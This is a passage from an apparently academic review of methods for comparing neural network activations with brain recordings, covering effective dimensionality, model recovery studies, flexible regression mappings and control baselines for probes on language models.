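Averaging before the regression cannot be the whole explanation, because effective dimensionality measured after averaging was also associated with higher Brain-Score results for IT, which came from regressions on the full activations. This measure therefore seems to reflect something other than the spectrum the regression uses, perhaps the variety of features the network has learned. If so, both findings can be right. Among similar convolutional networks, more varied features are associated with better IT scores, but the effective dimensionality of the regression's own inputs is a poor guide to the score unless the alignment is also known.

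Another negative result comes from a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues that first appeared in 2022. Among trained networks, effective dimensionality was unrelated to the score, although it was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the comparison mixed convolutional networks with transformers and other designs, whose spectra differ for reasons unrelated to learning, and that it did not average over positions. The first point is fair, but it narrows their claim considerably, because a measure that works only within one family of networks can't explain why one family predicts the brain better than another.

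More recently, *Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier* compared how well 12 geometric measures predict the brain scores of 117 vision networks, using fMRI responses to natural scenes. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio that earlier work had linked to learning new categories from a few examples. It predicted the score better than the networks' object recognition accuracy did. Elmoznino and Bonner had found that networks with high effective dimensionality also learn new categories more easily, so the two results may reflect the same property.

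For language models, researchers have mostly used intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the activations, assuming they lie on a curved surface. Bavaresco and colleagues found that in two models, Qwen3 and KaLM Embedding, the brain score peaked just after the last layers with high intrinsic dimensionality. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) related intrinsic dimensionality to scores for recordings from fMRI and from electrodes on the brain, and found weaker results with linear measures of dimensionality.

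Intrinsic dimensionality does not appear in the formula for the ridge error, and two layers with the same intrinsic dimensionality can have quite different spectra. If it does track the score, this is probably because layers with high intrinsic dimensionality also contain more of the abstract information that the brain responds to. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* proposes a stricter test, in which intrinsic dimensionality should systematically follow brain scores across layers. A score that peaks after the high-dimensional layers is at best a partial match.

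### How many directions does a good score need?

A network's score may depend on only a few of its many directions. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) tested this with six language models and three recordings of people listening to speech. It used reduced-rank regression, which fits all the targets together and makes every prediction from the same small set of directions. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the original number of dimensions, or 16 to 48 for a layer of 1,600 units, was enough to match the full regression.

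A network with only 48 directions would not necessarily do as well. The regression selected its directions from the whole spectrum for their ability to predict the brain. A network with few directions would have to contain the right ones already. This is Elmoznino and Bonner's argument for high dimensionality.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that many different vision networks share a set of directions. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared directions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. But they measured representational similarity, which compares the distances between pairs of images in the network with those in the brain. High-variance directions dominate such distances, as Lampinen and colleagues show. In their experiments, a network that answered both the easy and the hard question looked very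 similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

The target can also limit how many dimensions matter to the score. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) weighted the dimensions of visual brain responses by how well repeated measurements predicted one another. The first three carried 88.6 per cent of the weight on average. A network that predicts those three well will have a good overall score even if it misses the rest. This may be one reason very different networks score similarly.

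The remaining dimensions can still be meaningful despite their small weight. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variances in human visual cortex follow a power law, falling off gradually with no obvious cutoff, and that this pattern is consistent across people and brain regions. Recovering the small dimensions takes more data and raises an average score only slightly.

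The researcher's processing can also change the result. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, the main analysis reduced the features that describe each film to 64 dimensions. Keeping 128 raised the mean $R^2$ substantially, and the features then predicted activity across most of the cortex. In some frontal and parietal regions, they predicted it better than the visual features did. The two resulting maps could lead to quite different conclusions about where the brain represents the content of a film.

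### What the dispute implies for brain scores

If high effective dimensionality raises scores, a ranking of networks may partly reflect how well they suit linear regression. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* takes this argument furthest. It argues that the field adopted prediction accuracy as a stand-in for being a good model and then selected networks for it, so the field's results mainly rediscover general properties of linear regression. It calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and points to networks that predicted best but lacked key properties of the neural circuit.

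Elmoznino and Bonner's own theory gives this argument some support, because it implies that high-dimensional networks should generally predict neurons better even if the brain's responses are low-dimensional. A high score would therefore not show that the brain's responses are as high-dimensional as the network's. They also found the trend using representational similarity, which involves no fitted mapping. This shows only that the trend isn't specific to regression, because representational similarity also favours high-variance directions.

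The swaps by Canatar and colleagues are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that scores reflect only how well a spectrum suits regression. If that were true, giving a random network the spectrum of a trained one should have brought its IT score close to that of the trained network, but the score hardly changed. Trained networks scored higher because of the directions they had learned, which are informative about the network and the neurons. The argument is more convincing for the small differences between the best trained networks, where spectrum, sample size and penalty could each be enough to change the order.

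## Can the best-predicting network be the wrong one?

Researchers who rank networks by held-out score usually want to learn more than which one predicts best. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) present such a benchmark in *Brain-Score* and state its underlying assumption that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will also contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

The best-predicting network may be the wrong one if two premises hold. The first is that a flexible mapping can make quite different networks predict a target almost equally well. The second is that testing on held-out data can expose a mapping that fits noise, but not this problem, because a mapping that makes the wrong network predict well will also do so on new items.

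### When no test set can separate two networks

In one case the argument is simple algebra. Suppose that network B's activations equal network A's multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, so that $X_B = X_AM$. Then for any weights $w$,

$$X_Aw = X_B\,(M^{-1}w).$$

For any mapping from A, some mapping from B makes the same predictions, on new inputs as well as old ones. With enough examples and no penalty, the two held-out scores are identical. A test set that was larger or better separated from the training data would not distinguish A from B, since neither regression has fitted noise.

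When examples are few, a ridge penalty can make one network predict better than another that carries the same information. The penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance directions more, so prediction depends on how each network's variance is spread across directions. The difference in prediction closes as the data grow.

Real networks are not exact linear transformations of one another, so only evidence can show that their scores are similar. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, scored 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on the Brain-Score recordings from monkeys. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. In V1, however, three networks whose first stage imitates known properties of V1 clearly beat the rest, so the method can detect some differences. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues,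 in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, compared nine networks with human IT responses to 62 pictures of objects and found that all nine predicted the responses well after training and fitting.

Close scores could mean that the networks have learned much the same features, or that the regression hides their differences. Finding out which requires a target whose source is known.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

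In a model recovery study, researchers generate data from a known network, run the usual analysis on every candidate, and check whether the analysis identifies that network. Han and colleagues did this with six image-recognition networks: three convolutional ones (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), one with recurrent connections (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention.

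They took 3,000 units from one layer of a target network in place of neurons, and used every layer of every candidate network to predict each unit's responses to 3,200 pictures of objects. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but was trained from different random initial weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where this candidate was the target itself. They used ridge regression with nested cross-validation, and scored each layer by the median correlation across units. The targets had no measurement noise, so the test was easier than any real experiment.

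For most target layers, the correct architecture scored highest. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, another architecture did. For example, CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. For several other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

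The regression may have contributed to these errors. Han and colleagues tried only the same five penalties, from 0.01 to 100, for every network. If the networks' activations differ in scale, these penalties could suit some networks better than others. Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images in two networks and has no fitted weights. It ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though sometimes narrowly.

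Identification also depended on the images. Han and colleagues measured how far the correct architecture stood out with an index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{same}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{same}}+\bar s_{\text{other}}},$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is its score and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14. The index was lower for images of texture and noise than for pictures of objects or photographs, even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for V1 and V2. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as those on which the networks had trained, and often better. The comparison is not quite fair to the textures, because there were only 135 of them, against at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets, and a small training set could by itself make the scores less distinct.

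Neuroscientists are more likely to ask whether the brain resembles one kind of network than whether it resembles ResNet18 in particular. Han and colleagues therefore left out the target's own architecture and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The two groups' regression scores did not differ significantly for 3 of 12 layers of VGG13 and 6 of 18 layers of ResNet34, which are both convolutional, or for 1 of 24 layers of a large transformer. Even where the averages differed, individual scores overlapped considerably, so comparing one network of each kind could easily have favoured the wrong kind.

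### Twenty networks and human judgements

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) adds realistic noise, uses far more data, and replaces brain recordings with human judgements. In each trial, a person saw photographs of three objects from a set of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. The training data contain 4.5 million of these choices.

To predict them, Avitan and Golan multiplied the activations from a network's last representational layer by a matrix $W$ and took the similarity $S$ of two images to be the dot product of their transformed activations. The probability that image *a* is the odd one out is then

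$$\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

so people should usually reject the image outside the most similar pair. *T* sets how random the choices are. For a layer of 1,024 units, $W$ has more than a million weights. Its penalty works like a ridge penalty, but pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead of zero. A very strong penalty therefore leaves the network's own similarities unchanged.

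Each simulation began with one of 20 networks, fitted to the human choices. Avitan and Golan set its *T* so that simulated choices were as variable as human ones. (One person agrees with the majority of the others 67.8 per cent of the time.) They drew artificial choices from this network, then refitted all 20 networks from scratch to those choices. They chose the penalty on validation images and measured accuracy on images used for neither training nor validation. The analysis succeeded if the network that had produced the choices predicted them best.

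Guessing among the 20 candidates would pick the right network 5 per cent of the time. The analysis picked it in less than 20 per cent of simulations with a few thousand training trials, less than 50 per cent with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. The winning network made good predictions on held-out images, but it was the wrong network in more than a fifth of simulations, even with the most training data.

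A larger $W$ for networks with more units does not explain the failures. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 principal components, giving each a 500 × 500 matrix, recovery did not improve. Adding ten networks, most of them trained to match images with text, lowered recovery to about 70 per cent. In this larger set, the best-predicting network had the right type of training objective (labels, images alone, or images with text) in only about 73 per cent of simulations.

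The errors also followed a pattern. One network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, often ranked first on data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank below second on data they had produced themselves.

A network can predict data it generated less well than another network does, because its $W$ has to be learned again from limited, noisy choices. Avitan and Golan found that networks were harder to recover if fitting them to human choices had greatly changed the similarities between their images, or had left them with a high effective dimensionality. Such a network has to relearn a large change under a penalty that favours small ones. A network whose similarities were close to the human ones from the start has less to learn. CLIP ResNet-50 was one example, since fitting changed its similarities relatively little.

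In each fold, all the training trials came from the same pool of about 990 photographs, so increasing the number of trials from 100,000 to 4.2 million only added comparisons between the same images. Recovery might have kept rising with a larger set of photographs, but the simulations did not test this.

### Accuracy against identifiability

Avitan and Golan also varied how much freedom the mapping had. Their accuracies in predicting the real human choices, averaged here over the 20 networks, show how much that freedom helped. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

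| Mapping | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| One weight per unit (diagonal $W$) | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| 30 weighted sums of the units | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Full $W$ | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Fitting raised the average by 12 points and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst networks. With a full $W$, several networks did about equally well, and none was significantly better than all the others. The similarities from different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and were much closer afterwards.

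In the simulations, recovery fell as the mapping became more flexible and prediction improved. A researcher who picked the most accurate analysis would therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling networks apart. For 1,024 units, restricting the mapping to 30 weighted sums reduces the number of weights from a million to about 31,000, and the restricted mapping predicted the human data just as well. But the gap between the best and worst networks was no wider, so this restriction alone may not help much in identifying the right one.

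These results do not show that a stricter mapping is always safer, because Avitan and Golan used the same kind of mapping to generate the data and to analyse them. They therefore tested the diagonal analysis only on data from a diagonal mapping. If people's judgements depend on mixtures of a network's units, a diagonal analysis could reject the right network because it cannot form those mixtures.

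The severity of the trade-off for brain recordings is unknown, and Avitan and Golan state that it cannot be inferred from their results. An odd-one-out choice is one of three options, whereas a recording gives many continuous values for each stimulus, with noise that is correlated across voxels or neurons. The figure of 80 per cent also depends on which 20 networks they chose. Their test was also lenient in that the true source of the data was always among the candidates, which never happens in a real experiment.

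### Moving one network's brain score

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained network's score can change while its outputs stay almost the same. Their method changes the network's activations by taking small steps in its weights along directions that hardly affect its outputs. After each step, a little further training corrects any drift. The steps can also be chosen to raise or lower some other quantity, in this case how well the activations predict neurons.

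The score they report is the Brain-Score measure for IT, from 168 recording sites in monkeys that saw 3,200 images of objects. It works as follows:

1. Divide the images into ten folds.
2. On nine of the folds, use partial least squares to fit a mapping with 25 components from the activations to the responses.
3. On the tenth fold, compute the correlation $r_{j,f}$ between predicted and recorded responses at each site *j*.
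4. Take the median over sites, average over the ten folds, and divide by the noise ceiling of 0.82:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{0.82}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\operatorname*{median}_j\; r_{j,f}.$$

Partial least squares uses 25 components for every network, so there is no penalty to tune. But it favours high-variance directions, so a network's score can change if the same information lies along a direction with more or less variance.

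This score is awkward to steer by because partial least squares is iterative. Huang and colleagues steered by ridge regression instead. They projected the activations onto 64 fixed principal components, fitted the ridge weights on half of the steering images, and measured the correlation on the other half.

The first network they steered was a vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard. It scored 0.618 when steered down and 0.719 when steered up, which correspond to correlations of about 0.51 and 0.59 before division by the ceiling. It kept its original classification for at least 94 per cent of images. The scores of seven architectures evaluated in the same way spanned about 0.075, less than the 0.101 range within this one network. Steering moved the lowest-scoring of the seven from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images.

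The range of 0.101 comes from a change in the network's representation. The regression procedure and the number of components were the same at both ends, so the fitted weights differed only because the activations did. But Huang and colleagues had used brain recordings to choose those activations. This moved some of the fitting normally done in the mapping into the network, so part of the range may reflect the particular images and sites used for steering. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039. This is the better estimate of how much the network's general ability to predict IT changed, and it is still about half the spread across architectures.

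Huang and colleagues conclude that a network's score depends partly on which of many solutions its training happened to reach, as well as on its architecture, training objective and data. Their conclusion follows, but they searched deliberately for high and low scores. Ordinary training runs of one architecture may differ much less, and scoring several such runs would measure how much they vary. It is also unclear whether steering changed the information in the activations about the images or mainly moved existing information between directions of high and low variance. In either case, a lead of 0.03 for one architecture over another is weak evidence that the architecture is responsible, unless the lead persists across several trained copies of each.

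### The case for flexible mappings

A mapping can hide differences between a network and a brain, but it is unrealistic to do without one or to match each unit with one neuron. Ivanova and colleagues point out that without fitting, a theory would have to state in advance which neurons or voxels respond to a feature, and by how much. Anatomy does not provide this, and fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly. According to Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, the number of neurons in the human neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two. One-to-one matching is therefore too strict a test for a network, because even one person's brain would fail it as a model of another's.

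For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network is the right one. A brain–computer interface, for example, needs accurate predictions from any source. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the mapping should suit the question, and several of the questions they list don't require limiting its flexibility. To find out whether a brain area carries any information about a feature, a researcher only has to predict better than chance on held-out data, so a nonlinear mapping is as good as a linear one. To build a simulated brain for testing experiments before running them, the researcher needs predictions close to the noise ceiling, and could use raw pixels as the input if they predicted well enough.

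Comparing networks, by contrast, requires a limited mapping, because a flexible one can make up for the differences the comparison is meant to detect. But requiring the mapping to be linear is a crude limit. A linear mapping from thousands of activations can be very flexible, while a nonlinear one with a few parameters, such as a curve for the blood response in fMRI, can be quite restricted. Ivanova and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the mapping's complexity together with its accuracy. If two networks predict equally well, they would count the one that needs the simpler mapping as the closer match. One of their measures of complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, which can be read from a plot of held-out score against training set size. This plot measures how accessible the information is but doesn't show how the network computes it.

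### Letting other animals set the limit

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing how flexible a mapping should be by finding the smallest set of functions that maps one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same functions to compare networks with brains, testing whether a network's responses could be those of another animal.

A suitable mapping should find the same brain area similar across animals and different areas dissimilar. They measure this as

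$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between one animal's area and the same area in other animals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other areas. Suppose a moderately flexible mapping gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, for a result of 0.6. A very strict mapping finds everything dissimilar, say *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, and the result is only 0.11. A very flexible one finds everything similar, and with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15 the result is 0.33.

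Soft matching is a strict method that pairs individual units but allows for different numbers of them. In recordings from 31 mice, it was worse than ridge regression both at predicting one animal from others and at separating brain areas. Ridge regression also did best on both measures for fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. In copies of a network trained from different starting points, a seven-layer neural network used as the mapping was flexible enough to predict well but blurred the differences between layers. The best method for these copies undid the network's activation function, applied a linear mapping, and then applied the function again.

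Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting accurately and identifying mechanisms. This does not necessarily contradict Avitan and Golan, because the two studies involved different tasks. Thobani and colleagues needed to tell V1 from V4 across animals, while Avitan and Golan needed to tell apart 20 networks trained on similar photographs. A mapping can be strict enough for one task but not the other. For example, when Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression to predict human fMRI responses from several candidate networks, the scores hardly differed.

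They also ran the regression in reverse, predicting each network's activations from the brain's responses, to separate the candidates. Suppose the brain's responses contain feature *a*, one network contains only *a*, and another contains *a* and an unrelated feature *b* of equal variance. Both networks predict the brain perfectly, because ordinary encoding scores don't penalise a network for features the brain lacks. In reverse, the brain predicts all of the variance in the first network's activations but only half of the variance in the second's.

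When prediction was scored in both directions, the scores favoured a network trained so that neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in visual cortex. The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because units that resemble their neighbours may vary along fewer independent dimensions, which would make them easier to predict from any source. The reverse score, for predicting network units from neurons, also falls if the recording misses neurons that carry a feature, as Thobani and colleagues acknowledge.

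### Testing the pattern across brain regions

Another proposal keeps the usual mapping but sets stricter requirements for the network. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. They chose each network's layer on the training videos and tuned the ridge penalty over 19 values from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{9}$. They called a network equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95 per cent interval, which they computed by resampling the participants. For most brain regions, several quite different networks were equivalent.

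For almost every region, the top ridge scores matched or exceeded those from predicting one person's brain with another's. A recording from one person is a noisy predictor, while a network's activations have no measurement noise, so this result doesn't mean the networks are more brain-like than another person's brain. When Höfling and colleagues used the average of the other nine people's recordings as the predictor, the brain-to-brain scores were substantially higher.

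Their additional test uses the relations between regions. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and more distant regions worse still. This list of scores across regions was very consistent from person to person. If a network is a good model of V1, it should produce a similar list. In a made-up example with four regions:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's list |
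|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| Network P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Network Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.73 |

The two networks predict V1 equally well, but Q predicts everything else too, so we can learn little about V1 from its success there. In the real data, the V-JEPA 2 video networks had the highest scores overall, but their lists were a poor match for those of most regions. Requiring a network to be near the top on both measures ruled them out for most regions and greatly reduced the number of candidates. No network matched the brain's lists as closely as another person's brain did.

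Höfling and colleagues based the main version of this test on representational similarity, because the ridge scores had already reached the brain-to-brain level. They take the results to mean that a high score may be enough for a predictive tool but not for a model of how the brain computes. The test is limited because a region's list depends on which other regions the researcher includes and how noisy each one is. Höfling and colleagues used scores relative to each region's consistency across people, which should reduce the effect of noise.

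*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* applies a similar idea within a single region. It compares the dimensions of the response that a network predicts with those that other people's brains predict. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained one had similar overall accuracy but recovered different dimensions.

### Choosing stimuli on which networks disagree

All these tests reuse responses to images that were not chosen to distinguish the candidate networks. Han and colleagues recommend choosing stimuli for this purpose, as do Avitan and Golan. Han and colleagues give the example of a network with only local connections and one in which every unit can receive input from the whole image. A researcher could change two distant parts of a picture, separately and together, and check whether the effect of one change on a neuron depends on the other. The two networks may predict different results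 even if their average scores on ordinary photographs are equal.

More generally, a researcher can fit each candidate network to existing data, search for images on which the fitted predictions differ most, and record responses to those images. This keeps the flexible mapping but tests it where the candidates disagree. It cannot distinguish networks that are exact linear transformations of each other, since their predictions agree on every image. Trained networks are only approximately related in this way, so their predictions should differ on some images, but the differences must be larger than the recording noise to be detected.

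## Which comparisons show that the score belongs to the network?

Suppose a probe predicts latitude from a language model's activations with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.6. The activations may contain something like a map, or the probe may be using the words in each place name or benefiting from a split that put related places in both the training and test sets. A researcher can test these explanations by running the same regression, with the same penalty search and splits, on features that contain no map. If the probe also scores 0.6 on those features, the original score is not evidence of a map.

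Each set of features needs its own penalty λ, chosen by the same search. The researcher should also score both sets on the same items, leaving out any that one of them cannot represent.

Each comparison rules out some explanations and leaves others open:

| Comparison | What a clear win for the network rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets | Coding errors, and inflation from the search | Any real cue in the input, such as its length |
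| Random numbers for each item | A score that comes from the number of features alone | The same cues |
| Untrained network | Cues that the architecture passes on from the input | Any effect of training, relevant or not |
| Nuisance variables | The variables included | Variables that nobody included |
| Static word vectors | Fixed associations of the words | Richer associations, or knowing which place a name refers to |
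| Network reduced to as many components as the control | An advantage from extra features | Any source for the information |
| Whole groups held out | Recognition of familiar groups | Cues that all groups share |

### Scoring a probe on arbitrary labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the practice of testing a probe on meaningless labels. They wanted to know whether a probe that labels parts of speech finds them in the activations or learns the task from its training labels. In their control task, each distinct word is randomly given one of 45 labels and keeps it throughout the training and test sentences. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

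They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on parts of speech but by 21.6 points on random labels, so its extra flexibility mostly helps it memorise words.

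Choosing a penalty by held-out accuracy does not stop a probe from memorising the labels of individual words. The test sentences contain many of the same words as the training sentences, so memorised labels are still correct there, and memorising does not lower held-out accuracy. Hewitt and Liang point out that a small gap between training and test accuracy, the usual aim of regularisation, is not enough to make a probe selective.

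A model with little capacity to fit arbitrary labels can still score well for the wrong reason. A regression with a single weight can memorise almost nothing, but if that weight is on sentence length, it may still predict a voxel. Likewise, a part-of-speech probe that relied on endings such as "-ly" would do well on the real task and badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property, but this probe's score would come from spelling.

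Accuracy on the control task also depends on the activations, because activations that identify a word also determine its random label. The same linear probe scores slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent against 97.2), but its selectivity is higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity as a measure because of this dependence on the activations. Its method reached 74.5 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

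The method suits properties of words, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, but how to extend it to sentences is less clear. It can't be applied directly to places, because each name occurs only once and no probe could predict a random label for a name it had never seen. A closer counterpart would be to give each country a random latitude. A probe could predict these values only if the activations identified the country and the probe had learned that country's random latitude in training. If it predicted them as well as it predicts real latitudes, the probe would be learning the geography from its training targets.

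*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict which hidden states succeed when patched into the model, and states from early positions succeed more often than states from late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes score higher than the second control, with an average AUC difference of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their accuracy.

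### Shuffled targets and random features

The simplest control is to permute the training targets, refit the regression and score it on the true test targets. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, this tests whether the score depends on the match between activations and labels rather than on the balance of labels or the fitting procedure.

Shuffling the labels is good at exposing the bias that comes from searching for the best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether language models had answered medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to chance. But the best layer for each model averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the question, and one reached 0.62. Choosing the best layer accounts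 for this excess, so a best-layer score on the real labels should be compared with about 0.56, not 0.5. The scores on the real labels were between 0.71 and 0.77, well above that.

The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness rather than "spurious structure in the hidden states". Shuffling the labels cannot show this, because it breaks their link to everything, including spurious cues, so a probe that relied on those cues would also beat the shuffled control. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes classified descriptions into ten emotions. Accuracy was 63.6 per cent at the best layer and 10.6 per cent with shuffled labels, but a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no network, reached 54.6 per cent. The best layer's lead was therefore 53 points over the shuffled control and 9 points over the word-frequency classifier.

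Shuffling can also remove the confound that the researcher should worry about. With a random split, for instance, drift shared within each passage can produce a positive score by itself. Shuffling individual sentences destroys the drift, so the control score falls to zero and the original score looks genuine. Exchanging whole passages, or shifting the recording in time, keeps the drift in place.

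For regressions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages the error over ten permutations and reports the probe error reduction:

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}.$$

For ordinary least squares, the error reduction relative to shuffled targets is about $\rho^2$, the share of the target's variance that the units explain. By the formula given earlier, the expected squared error is about $(1-\rho^2)(1+c)$ times the target's variance with real targets and $1+c$ times the variance with shuffled ones, where $c = (d+1)/(n-d-1)$. The factor $1+c$ cancels when one error is divided by the other. With 1,000 examples, 600 units and a $\rho^2$ of 0.5, $R^2$ is −0.25, but the error reduction is 0.5.

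With a tuned ridge penalty, the advantage disappears because the search on shuffled targets tends to choose a very large λ. The control then predicts the mean, and the error reduction equals $R^2$. Some studies, including work on chains of reasoning, instead fit the control with the penalty chosen for the real probe. This measures how well a mapping of that flexibility can fit arbitrary labels. Repeating the search tests the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, so it is the better check for selection bias.

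Another control replaces the activations, rather than the targets, with random features. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used random vectors with the same variance as the language model BERT's embeddings, to test whether any high-dimensional space would work as well. Random vectors would not work as well on independent test items. Adding features unrelated to the items cannot raise the expected held-out score, and lowers it without a strong penalty, so beating random features is only weak evidence that the score belongs to the network.

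A control made of independent random numbers usually has a flatter spectrum than the activations, even when the total variance matches, so the same λ leaves the control with more effective degrees of freedom. Shuffling the rows of $X$, so that each item gets another item's activations, avoids this because it does not change the singular values.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights is a harder control to beat, because its activations still depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed BERT for sentiment and found that every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from randomly reinitialised copies of the network. On a second task, only the middle layers outperformed the copies. Random guessing is a weak baseline because beating it requires only that the input contain a cue to the label.

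A network may have learned something from training even if an untrained version scores about as well. In the part-of-speech experiments, an untrained version of ELMo scored 96.3 per cent, almost the same as the second layer of the trained one, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. They also report that Zhang and Bowman found a similar tie in 2018, but that the trained networks scored clearly higher when the probes had less training data. Comparing the two networks with several amounts of probe training data is therefore more informative than comparing them with only one.

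If the trained network scores higher, the next question is which part of its training was responsible. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests this well by comparing brain scores for five networks trained on simple stories, 20 trained on computer code and three with random weights. The difference between stories and code isolates the effect of natural language better than the difference between stories and no training. Each network counts as one observation. Its score is the average over all twelve layers, a choice made in advance to avoid inflating the score by picking the best layer.

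### Place and time from word vectors

Barenholtz used static word vectors, the context-free kind built from which words appear together, as a control for two of the datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark released: the places, and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. The features for a name are the average of the vectors of its words. Each set of features went through the same ridge regression on the original split, with a penalty chosen by the same search, and a validation set inside the training data determined the layer. The held-out $R^2$ values are:

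| Features | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same layer, 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

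The fifth row controls for the flexibility of the regression. Llama-2 supplies 4,096 activations and the word vectors have 300 dimensions, so the network might have scored higher because the regression had more predictors. Reducing the activations to 300 principal components lowered the score by at most 0.02, which rules out this explanation. (A large drop would have been ambiguous, because the reduction might have removed low-variance directions that the target depended on.) Equal width does not make a comparison fair in every respect. For instance, reducing 20 networks to 500 components did not help to identify the one that had generated the data.

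The other rows concern where the information comes from. Word vectors predict about half the variance in coordinates, although nobody built them to hold coordinates. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in each part of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to words tied to American universities.

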